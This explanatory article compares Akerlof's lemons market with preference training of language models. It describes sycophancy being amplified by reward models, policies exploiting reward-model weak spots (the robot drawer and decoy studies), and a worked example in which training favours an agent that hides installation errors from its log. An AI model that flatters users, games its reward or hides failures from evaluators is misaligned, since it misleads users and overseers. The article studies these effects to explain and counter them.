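# Does Akerlof's lemons model predict which AI outputs training on human preferences rewards?

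## What is a lemons market, and how are AI models trained on human preferences?

In a lemons market, sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers cannot tell, so the better goods drop out. The name comes from American slang for a car that turns out to be bad after purchase. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show that this gap in knowledge can shrink a market or even destroy it, even when every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

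Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar information gap. They train these models partly on human judgements. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the one they think is better, and training then makes answers like the winner more likely. The person usually can't check everything that matters. In five minutes, a reader can see whether an answer is clear and polite, but may not be able to tell whether the study it cites exists. If sound answers and merely plausible ones win equally often, the training doesn't favour the sound ones. Whether Akerlof's used-car model describes what could follow depends on the details of how the car market and the training each work.

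### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof assumes two groups of people. The first group owns N cars, whose quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner gets x units of value from keeping a car of quality x. The second group has no cars, but its members would get 1.5x units from the same car. Every car ought to change hands, since each sale would create 0.5x units of value.

Owners know x. Buyers know only how quality varies across the whole stock, and because they cannot tell one car from another, all cars sell at a single price p. An owner sells only if p is at least x. At any price up to 2, then, the cars on offer are those with quality between 0 and p, and their average quality is p/2. A buyer who understands this expects to get

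> 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

and nobody knowingly pays p for something worth 0.75p. Raising the price doesn't help, because a higher price brings out better cars only half as fast as it rises. Above 2 every car is on offer, but the average quality is then 1 and a buyer will pay at most 1.5. So no trade happens at any price.

Suppose trading happens in rounds, and buyers start by offering 1.5, the value to them of an average car from the full stock. Owners of cars better than 1.5 don't sell. The remaining cars average 0.75, so buyers cut their offer to 1.125, and the owners of cars between 1.125 and 1.5 withdraw too. The next offer is about 0.84, and each later offer is a quarter lower than the one before. Akerlof describes such a chain as "the bad driving out the not-so-bad driving out the medium", and so on up the scale.

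Cars would still sell if owners knew as little about them as buyers do. An owner would value any car at the average, 1, and a buyer would value it at 1.5, so both would accept any price in between. Akerlof shows that where the price settles in that range depends on how much money the buyers have. If they can afford all the cars, the two groups together gain half a unit of value per car, and this gain is lost when only the owners know each car's quality.

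The total collapse depends on the numbers, though. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners do, they would pay enough for every owner to sell. Every car would also sell if the factor stayed at 1.5 but quality ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 2, even though owners would still know each car's quality and buyers would not. At a price of 2, every owner would be willing to sell, and the average car would have quality 1.5 and be worth 2.25 to a buyer.

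A version with two kinds of car is closer to what most people mean by a lemons market. In his lecture notes *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, David Autor (2004) supposes that buyers value a good used car at $2,000 and a lemon at $1,000, while owners value them at $1,600 and $800. If 40% of the cars are lemons, a car picked at random is worth $1,600 to a buyer, which is just enough to persuade the owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, it is worth only $1,500, so the owners of good cars won't sell, and the price falls to between $800 and $1,000. The market survives, but only lemons are traded.

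### What the result needs

Akerlof's argument rests on five conditions, and dropping any one of them changes the outcome.

1. Owners know the quality of their own cars. Otherwise the better cars in particular have no reason to stay at home.
2. Buyers cannot judge a car before they pay. If they could, each car would fetch its own price.
3. Owners can keep the car, and a better car is worth more to keep. Autor's notes contain a useful contrast here. New-car dealers in the example sell whatever is on the lot at the sticker price, good cars and lemons alike. Buyers pay the average value, some of them are unlucky, and no good car leaves the market.
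4. One price covers all cars. An owner who could prove a car's quality would ask for more, which is how guarantees, brand names and licences, the remedies that Akerlof lists, do their work.
5. Buyers judge the average quality of what is on offer correctly, and lower their offers when it falls. Autor calls it Akerlof's critical insight that buyers know that sellers know more.

The fifth condition is easy to overlook, but without it the market does not spiral. Suppose buyers go on believing that the average car on offer has quality 1, and so pay 1.5. Three quarters of all owners sell. Their cars have an average quality of 0.75 and are worth 1.125 to buyers on average, so buyers lose an average of 0.375 per car. The best quarter of the cars has still left the market, but no more follow, because the buyers' mistaken belief keeps the price at 1.5.

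The third condition makes the process one of selection, because a seller who knows a car is good withholds it for that reason. Without that decision, buyers would still face hidden defects, but the defects would no longer affect which cars reach them.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

Economists call this mechanism adverse selection. One side knows the quality of what is being traded and uses that private knowledge to decide whether to trade, which makes what is on offer worse. The term comes from insurance, where the customer knows more than the insurer. Akerlof's example is medical insurance for older Americans. If an insurer raises its premium to cover the higher costs of the old, the healthiest customers give up their policies first, those who remain are sicker, and the premium is again too low. Akerlof cites a 1956 survey of 2,809 families in which hospital insurance covered 63%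 of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. The figures fit the theory but don't prove it, because most medical insurance at the time was group insurance. Akerlof says group insurance generally selected healthy people, since they needed adequate health to hold a job, and that would also produce a drop in coverage at retirement age.

Moral hazard is poor effort that results when the side that pays cannot observe what the other side does. For example, a driver who gets full insurance may then park less carefully. Moral hazard resembles adverse selection, but in adverse selection the quality exists before the deal and the terms determine who takes part, whereas in moral hazard the terms change the quality itself.

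The opening pages of Akerlof's paper describe sellers who have an incentive to market poor merchandise because good quality mostly improves the average reputation of all sellers and hardly rewards the one who supplied it. A seller who responds by making worse goods is cutting effort, which is moral hazard rather than adverse selection. In the derivation above, however, the quality of the cars is fixed, and their owners only decide whether to sell. The distinction matters for AI training because training changes what a language model produces.

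### When buyers find out

The harm from a gap in knowledge also depends on when, if ever, the buyer learns how good the product is. Economists use this to sort goods into three types. Buyers can judge a search good before they pay, as with the colour of a shirt. They can judge an experience good only by using it, as with a restaurant meal. They may never be able to judge a credence good, even afterwards. For example, a patient who recovers after an operation often cannot tell whether it was necessary. A used car is mostly an experience good, so its owner, who has driven it, can judge it better than the buyer.

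A language model's answer can be a search good, an experience good and a credence good at once. Readers can see its tone, length and layout immediately. They find out some weeks later whether its code keeps working under heavy use. They may never find out that a confident statement about a medieval trade route is wrong. As Autor notes, information in general is very hard to measure or verify, and a seller can't let a customer sample it without handing it over.

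Visible quality means the features of an output that the person judging it can assess with the time and tools available. Hidden quality means the features that matter to the user but that the judge cannot assess. Which features are hidden depends on the judge, since a specialist with an afternoon and a search engine can assess more than a generalist with three minutes. Judgements for training usually come soon after the output appears, so any feature that only use would reveal is hidden at that point, even if users will discover it later.

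### Training on preferences, step by step

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the method is built on comparisons between answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

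Preference training starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and, usually, to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible output for a given prompt. The base policy is the model before preference training.

The developer gives this policy a prompt and samples two outputs. Lambert notes that the outputs should come from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in their typical outputs, and comparisons between another model's outputs carry over less well.

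An evaluator then reads both outputs and says which is better. Many evaluators are paid labellers, and others are ordinary users of an app that shows them two answers. They often choose from five options, ranging from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early work used eight options, with no tie. To train the reward model, developers typically record only which output won. This record, called a preference label, doesn't include how strong the preference was or the reasons for it. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong.

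These labels are expensive. A contract that Lambert treats as small costs about $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, with a larger share thrown away from the early batches than from the later ones. The labels can also be biased, for example toward longer answers or answers that agree with the user.

To turn many such labels into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each output has a score r, and that the chance of an evaluator preferring output A to output B is

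> P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Lambert derives the formula from a simpler one, in which every item has a positive strength and wins in proportion to it, so an item with strength 3 beats an item with strength 1 three times in four. The score is the logarithm of the strength.

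Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own, and adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. The scores summarise evaluators' choices, whatever the reasons for them. If 73 evaluators in 100 prefer A, it leads by one point, whether they prefer it for its accuracy or its tidier headings. Two outputs that differ only in hidden quality would split the evaluators evenly and receive equal scores.

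Since nobody can label every possible output, the developer trains a second model to predict the scores. This reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component that reads the prompt and the output and returns one number. For each labelled pair, training minimises

> −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

This quantity is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen output two points above the rejected one, 0.69 when it scores the two equally, and 2.13 when it scores the rejected one two points higher. Large mistakes therefore change the model's settings most. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to go through the data only once, because repetition leads the reward model to memorise the pairs.

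In the last step the policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Left to run freely, this would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a learned reward model as an approximation with holes that a policy can find. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the policy maximises

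> average score − β × average of log( probability under the new policy / probability under the base policy )

The averages are taken over the new policy's outputs, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. An output that the new policy produces ten times as often as the base policy did adds 2.3β to the penalty. The smaller β is, the more the scores outweigh the penalty and the further the policy can move from the base. Optimisation pressure is how far training pushes the policy away from the base towards high scores.

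The penalty only limits how far the policy moves from its old behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was accurate. It doesn't supply the information about hidden quality that the labels left out.

### Where the rewards come from in 2025 and 2026

Few developers now rely on human labels alone. For some tasks, a program can judge the output by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* recommends making tasks checkable like this whenever possible, because the resulting reward is inexpensive and consistent and gives the model fewer flaws to exploit. For open-ended work, developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have another AI model grade each output against it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the AI judge. AI models can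 also supply preference labels in place of people. In mathematics, developers can also form a preference pair without a judge by taking a correct solution as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser.

What the leading companies disclose is consistent with a mixture, but it is thin.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest description of how signals combine. OpenAI says it fine-tunes models on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning on several weighted signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, conformity with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. An update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), filed under EU law, lists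 synthetic data, user interactions and material from vendors and experienced professionals. The summary has no entry for preference labels, but the form covers sources of data, not training methods, so the omission is little evidence that OpenAI doesn't use them.

The other large developers do mention human preferences. According to the *Claude Opus 5 System Card*, Anthropic pays workers on data platforms for "preference selection" and also trains on data generated by other models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the post-training material, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) does the same for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes Gemini 3.5 Flash. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* both refer to reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals",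 but neither gives a breakdown.

None of these companies gives the proportions of human and AI preference data it uses. Lambert writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Still, human labels have probably not become marginal. In 2025, Lambert described RLHF and related methods in the newsletter Interconnects as "absolutely central to current models", when most attention had moved to reasoning and automatic checks.

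For the comparison with Akerlof, the kind of task each method scores matters more than the exact shares. Programs check outputs where correctness is easy to establish. Learned reward models, based on human and AI judgements, score open-ended tasks such as advice, explanation and long written work, where a judge is least able to see everything that matters.

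## How does preference training choose among outputs, and is it the way a lemons market does?

Akerlof's model maps most naturally onto training with the policy as the seller, the evaluator as the buyer and the reward as the price. Parts of this fit well. The evaluator can't see hidden quality, and two outputs that look alike earn the same reward, just as two cars that look alike sell for the same price. A higher reward also leads to more outputs of the same kind. But training has no equivalent of owners keeping their good cars, which is why good cars disappear from the market in Akerlof's model.

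### No output can leave

Every car owner has a reservation price, the lowest price they would accept, and it is higher for better cars. Outputs have no reservation price because the developer samples them from the policy and shows them to evaluators, and a sound answer has no other use in which it would be worth more than a flawed one.

Akerlof quotes an insurance textbook that ties adverse selection to the customer's "freedom to buy or not to buy", and uses the same point to argue for Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Private insurers may be unable to cover older people at any premium, even if each would pay the expected cost of their own care. A scheme that covers everyone avoids this because the healthy can't drop out. Outputs in training, like people in such a scheme, can't drop out.

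Training also has only one seller. In the car market, each owner decides whether to sell one car, so owners of good cars can keep them while owners of bad cars sell. In training, one policy produces both sound and flawed outputs, and the developer takes them all, as the new-car dealers in Autor's example sell good cars and lemons off the same lot. The policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the total supply can't shrink, and an output becomes rarer only if others become more common. Even a refusal to answer is an output, which evaluators compare with the alternatives. If a model could distinguish its sound outputs from its flawed ones, as a car's owner can tell a good car from a lemon, that alone wouldn't give it an owner's reason to hold the good ones back.

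The falling price has no counterpart either. Suppose evaluators learn that many outputs contain invented references and, like wary car buyers, value every output d points less. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

> P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − d) − (r_B − d)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

and the discount cancels. An output that led by one point still leads by one point and still wins 73% of the time, however suspicious the evaluators have become. Distrust changes the labels only if it falls more heavily on one output than on the other, which depends on what evaluators believe about the parts they haven't seen.

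### The covariance rule

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out what determines which outputs preference training makes more common. They study sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false, but their result holds for any trait of an output.

They start from the policy that would do best under the usual training objective, penalty included. For a prompt x, this ideal policy gives an output y the probability

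> π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability of the output before preference training, and r(x, y) is its reward. The weight exp(βr) grows with the reward. Z(x) is the average weight over the base policy's outputs, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Optimisation pressure is measured by β, and a larger β moves the policy further. This β is one divided by the penalty weight, which is also usually written as β, so a penalty weight of 0.1 means β = 10 here. With β = 1, if one output scores two points above another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 7.4.

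On this account, training reweights the outputs the base policy already produces. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt multiplies all the weights and their normalizing constant, Z, by the same factor, so the output probabilities don't change. A uniform discount would therefore have no effect at this step, even if evaluators scored each output separately instead of comparing two.

Now let g be any trait that one can express as a number, such as 1 for a sound output and 0 for a flawed one. Its average under the trained policy is the average of g × exp(βr) over the base policy's outputs, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average gives

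> change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to have larger weights, and negative when they tend to have smaller ones. Since Z is always positive, the sign of the covariance determines whether the trait spreads. The trait can spread even if the evaluator doesn't care about it or can't see it.

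For a trait that an output either has or lacks, the rule becomes

> change in the trait's share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the share of base outputs with the trait, m₁ is their average weight and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the outputs have the trait and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. Shapira and colleagues point out a consequence for sycophancy. If the base policy is sure of its facts whatever the user believes, it produces hardly any agreeing outputs for training to amplify.

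### Polished answers and sound answers

Suppose evaluators can see whether an answer is polished but not whether it is sound. Polished outputs earn a reward of 1 and plain ones 0. Let exp(β) be 4, so each polished output carries four times the weight of a plain one, and let half of the base policy's outputs be sound. The share of sound outputs after training depends on how polish and soundness are correlated in the base policy.

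| Polished share of sound outputs | Polished share of flawed outputs | Sound share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 68% |
| 20% | 80% | 32% |

When polish is more common in sound outputs than in flawed ones, the average weight of a sound output is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4, and that of a flawed one is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The overall average, Z, is 2.5, so the sound share rises by 0.25 × (3.4 − 1.6) / 2.5 = 0.18, from 50% to 68%. Swapping the two polished shares lowers the sound share to 32% instead. If polish is independent of soundness, both groups have the same average weight and the sound share stays at 50% at any pressure.

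The evaluators are equally ignorant in all three cases, but the base policy differs. Extreme pressure would leave only polished outputs, so the sound share could rise to at most 80% in the favourable case and fall to no lower than 20% in the unfavourable one.

The unfavourable case is plausible. A careful answer to a hard question contains hedges and exceptions, so an evaluator may find it less smooth to read than a confident mistake. Flawed outputs can then crowd out sound ones even though nobody can tell them apart. Training therefore differs from the two cases that Akerlof compares. Bad money drives out good under Gresham's law, where both sides of a trade can presumably tell the difference, and bad cars drive out good ones in a market where only the sellers can.

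### Gentle and strong pressure

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the rule simplifies to

> change in the average of g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

A trait then spreads if outputs with it score higher on average than outputs without it. In the favourable polish case, the approximation gives a rise of 21 points instead of the exact 18, because it assumes gentle pressure and exp(β) = 4 is too strong. At β = 0.1, the approximate and exact calculations both give 1.5 points.

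The effect of strong pressure depends less on average scores and more on the very highest ones, which can reverse the direction of the change. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample, adapted here to soundness. Again let half the outputs be sound, and let every sound output score 1. Nine in ten flawed outputs score 0, but one in ten scores 3 because it happens to hit a weak spot in the reward model. Sound outputs therefore average 1 and flawed outputs 0.3. At β = 0.5 the sound share rises to 55%, but at β = 1 it is 48%, and at β = 2 it falls to 15%, because the few flawed outputs with top scores outweigh all the others. A developer who checked only after training at β = 0.5 would conclude that the reward model improves soundness.

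Developers can also apply pressure without changing the policy at all. In best-of-N selection, they draw N outputs from the base policy and keep the one with the highest reward. For this method Shapira and colleagues obtain

> change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than the output in question. With N = 4, an output that beats 90% of the others carries a weight of 2.9, one in the middle 0.5, and one that beats only a quarter 0.06. Only the ranking counts, so a lead of ten points is worth no more than a lead of one if it gives the same rank. This formula describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the exponential formula describes an ideal that real training algorithms approximate.

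### How labellers' tastes become a reward gap

Selection amplifies what the reward already favours, so Shapira and colleagues look for the source of sycophancy in the labels. When a user states a false belief in a prompt, some outputs agree with it and others correct it. Only pairs with one output of each kind can create a gap in reward between the two groups.

The paper's measure of labeller bias is the log-odds that the agreeing output wins, averaged over all mixed pairs. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the output's chance of winning to its chance of losing. If the labellers' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the developer has unlimited labels and a flexible enough reward model, this bias equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting outputs. Under these conditions, if labellers pick the agreeing output in 60% of every kind of mixed pair, agreeing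 outputs get an average reward 0.41 points higher than correcting ones.

Agreeing outputs can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections, though. Suppose nine in ten agreeing outputs beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing outputs then win 54% of mixed pairs, but their average reward is about 0.09 points lower than the correction's, because an output with a 1% chance of winning has a reward 4.6 points below it. The reward gap can also have the wrong sign if the labellers' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four outputs in which the bias is +0.32 and the fitted reward gap is −0.07. They prove that a positive bias still produces a positive gap when it is large enough compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs.

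A modest bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), independent errors average out over many labels, but a systematic shift can enter the reward model. In the ideal trained policy, a shift of Δr in the reward gap between two outputs multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the penalty weight. If λ is 0.1, the 0.41-point lead from a 60% preference would multiply the odds by about 58. The size of this effect in real systems still needs to be measured, according to the paper.

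It is less clear why labellers would favour agreement. They may like an answer that sounds supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when users click thumbs-up in a chat app. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

### How often reward models favour agreement

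To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added a user's mistaken view. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think it can but aren't sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

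Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?". Corrections therefore scored higher on average on most prompts, and the covariance was positive on some prompts and negative on others within a single reward model.

They then split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N to a Llama 3 model that had not yet gone through preference training. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

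The best-of-N result follows almost automatically, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, but it does show that a gap measured on one model's scripted answers carried over to answers that another model wrote freely. The 30–40% figure is less secure because the two sets of instructions changed the style of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly have rewarded the encouraging style. They also note that companies often use much larger reward models than these.

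### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. Let A be 1 for an output that agrees with the user and 0 for one that doesn't. On prompts with a false belief, the developer replaces the reward r with r − λA, where λ now stands for the size of the penalty on agreement:

> λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

As before, m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of outputs with and without the trait, which here is agreement. If the formula gives a negative number, no correction is necessary. The corrected reward leads to the policy closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, so it keeps as much of the rest of the training as possible.

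In the unfavourable polish case, flawed outputs have an average weight of 3.4 and sound ones 1.6. Taking 0.54 points off every flawed output would bring the sound share back from 32% to 50%. This correction would not raise the share above 50%, because it only prevents a decline.

It also requires information that the reward doesn't contain. To penalise flawed outputs, the developer has to identify them, and a developer who could do that could reward soundness directly. Sycophancy is somewhat easier to penalise, because a program can often detect agreement without checking whether the user is right, but the developer still has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. Agreement can also be implicit, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues prove their result but don't test it in training. They cite earlier experiments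 by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### Predicting what robots learn

Best-of-N can only choose among outputs the base policy already produces, while full training can also create new behaviour. The best test of the rule under full training is *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that judges camera images of the attempt. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but openings of the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When the simulator rewarded actual completion of the task instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings barely changed.

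On the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, with averages of 0.64 and 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, because in most failures the arm made little progress. Successes and wrong-drawer openings both scored far above that average, so training made both more common and obvious failures less common. The same could happen with text if obviously bad answers are common at first. Training can then increase the shares of both sound answers and plausible but wrong ones, and a developer who tracks only the sound ones would see steady improvement.

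In a task that required stacking one cube and leaving a decoy alone, Luo and colleagues predicted before training whether decoy stacks would increase. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the correct cube. In one of three arrangements, Robometer gave decoy stacks a higher average score than correct stacks (0.67 against 0.55), and training raised the share of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, Luo and colleagues predicted no increase, and the share fell from 18% to zero.

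The prediction held in all nine of their full-training studies, and they had made it in advance for seven. In 26 simpler settings, where training could only choose among a fixed set of options, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in these failures was 0.89. Two of the simpler training runs also showed the reversal under strong pressure. The policy settled on the highest-scoring behaviours, wrong-drawer openings came to dominate, and successes fell.

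This is good evidence that the rule holds in real training, at least for the direction of change. Luo and colleagues describe it as a first approximation for full training because training also creates new behaviour. Using the rule also takes some judgement about which outcomes compete with each other, and these differed between drawers and cubes.

### The same equation in evolution and in the car market

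Biologists have a very similar formula. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In the notation of Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law*, it amounts to

> change in average trait = Cov(w, trait) + average of (w × change in trait)

where w is relative fitness, the growth of each type compared with the average. The covariance is the part due to selection. The other term, which biologists call transmission, covers changes in the trait itself between parents and offspring. Frank argues that natural selection and most learning algorithms share this structure. For a model's outputs the transmission term is zero, because a given text is just as sound or as sycophantic after training as before. If w is exp(βr)/Z, what remains is the covariance rule.

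Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, apply the equation to reinforcement learning step by step. They call a trait a hitchhiker if training changes it even though the reward doesn't target it. In a small artificial policy with 8,192 possible prompt-answer pairs, they rewarded only an underlying quality and varied how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with it. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. Training couldn't increase the trait if no answer had it.

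Soubki and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training question came with a user's hint, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They then measured how much a wrong hint shifted the model's answers towards the hinted answer. Covariances estimated at each of the 100 training steps added up to nearly the measured change in this effect. No human preferences entered the reward, so labellers' taste for agreement played no part.

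The close match confirms less than it appears to, because the Price equation is an identity and holds for any change. The experiment mainly shows that developers can estimate the covariance from samples. *Price's equation made clear* points out that not every covariance describes selection. In training, the covariance can be read as selection because the reward changes how often each output occurs.

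The equation also fits Akerlof's car market. At a price of 1.5, cars with quality above 1.5 get a weight of zero and the others get 4/3, which makes the average weight 1. The covariance between weight and quality is −0.25, so average quality falls from 1 among all cars to 0.75 among those on offer. The covariance is negative at every price between 0 and 2 because the owners who stay out always have the best cars.

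The lemons result depends on who stays out of the market and why, and real markets vary. Einav and Finkelstein (2011) report in *Selection in Insurance Markets* that researchers had found adverse selection in some insurance markets but not in others. They also report that some markets showed the opposite, "advantageous selection", in which lower-risk people are the ones who buy insurance.

If car owners tossed a coin to decide whether to sell, the average car on offer would have a quality of 1, and buyers would value it at 1.5, even though they still couldn't tell good cars from bad. Preference training works like this coin toss when the features evaluators can see are unrelated to soundness. In that case, the evaluators' ignorance alone doesn't change the share of outputs that are sound. In Akerlof's example, buyers' ignorance is enough to lower the quality of the cars on offer, because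 owners know how good their cars are when they decide whether to sell.

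## What does training reward when evaluators see only part of the work?

If evaluators trust every output a little less, training selects the same outputs as before, because lowering every rating by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. But evaluators rarely distrust all outputs equally. A user who rates an answer that ChatGPT wrote after searching the web doesn't see the pages the model read, so they have to guess how well it used them, and they guess more generously for some answers than for others. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) uses the term partial observability for cases where the evaluator sees only part of what the model did. It works out what preference training rewards when evaluators fill the gaps with their own beliefs.

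### Judging what might have happened

In their theory, a model at work passes through a sequence of states, such as "drivers installed" or "installation failed". Each state has a reward, and the sum of the rewards is the true return of the sequence, G. The evaluator cares about G but sees only a trace of what happened, such as a log file. From the log o, the evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which is the probability that sequence s produced it, and values the log accordingly:

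> apparent return = sum over all sequences s of B(s | o) × G(s)

If an evaluator believes a log is equally likely to come from a sequence with a return of 2 or one with a return of −4, the log's apparent return is the average, −1. These beliefs can be any probabilities, sensible or not. Evaluators compare logs according to the Bradley-Terry model, with apparent returns as the scores.

A developer who wrongly assumes that the evaluator saw everything takes these preferences at face value. With unlimited labels, the reward model then learns the apparent return of every sequence, up to an additive constant, and training optimizes the policy for the highest average apparent return. The covariance rule still describes which traits spread, but the theory also explains where the reward comes from.

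### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Averaged over everything a policy does, this gives

> apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training produces the policy that looks best, but a different policy is truly best and looks worse. The trained policy then has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best one. By the equation, it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

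In Lang and colleagues' terms, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has more overestimation and a higher apparent return than the best policy. It shows overjustification if it has less underestimation and a lower true return than the best policy. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work. The supervisor learns more about the work, but spending 15 minutes on it would have left time to plan the next steps, a better use of the meeting.

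They prove that a policy trained in this way must show at least one of the two if it isn't truly best. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, because otherwise the reward model may not learn the apparent return exactly. It also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model.

The proof is little more than arithmetic, so the theorem holds for any beliefs, but a developer can't use it to work out how often training goes wrong or how badly. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it as an inequality that at least connects the two kinds of loss. If the trained policy earns 3 units less true return than the best policy, the evaluator's net error in its favour must be at least 3 units larger than for the best policy.

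"Deceptive" here describes an effect on the evaluator's beliefs and doesn't require intention. Overestimation alone doesn't prove that a policy is bad, since Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best available action looks better than it is.

### When silence hides an error

In their first worked example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards) with normal logging, or install CUDA with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. The drivers are worth 1. CUDA adds 10 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. A hidden failure subtracts a further r, set to 1 here, because users dislike it more than a visible one.

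If the agent stops, the log mentions the drivers and nothing else. It looks exactly the same if CUDA fails and the agent hides the error. Let h be the evaluator's probability that such a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure −5, so the silent log has an apparent return of 1 − 6h. A visible failure is worth −4. Hiding errors therefore pays whenever

> 1 − 6h > −4, that is, h < 5/6

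Training stops rewarding silence only when the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. That figure assumes r = 1. The general threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is larger for evaluators who mind hidden failures more. At r = 5, the threshold falls to 50%.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time and the evaluator's suspicion h is also 50%.

| After installing the drivers | True return | Apparent return |
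|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, although that policy is worth half a unit less than honest logging. The evaluator overestimates its value by 1.5 units. This is deceptive inflation, which a more suspicious evaluator would have prevented.

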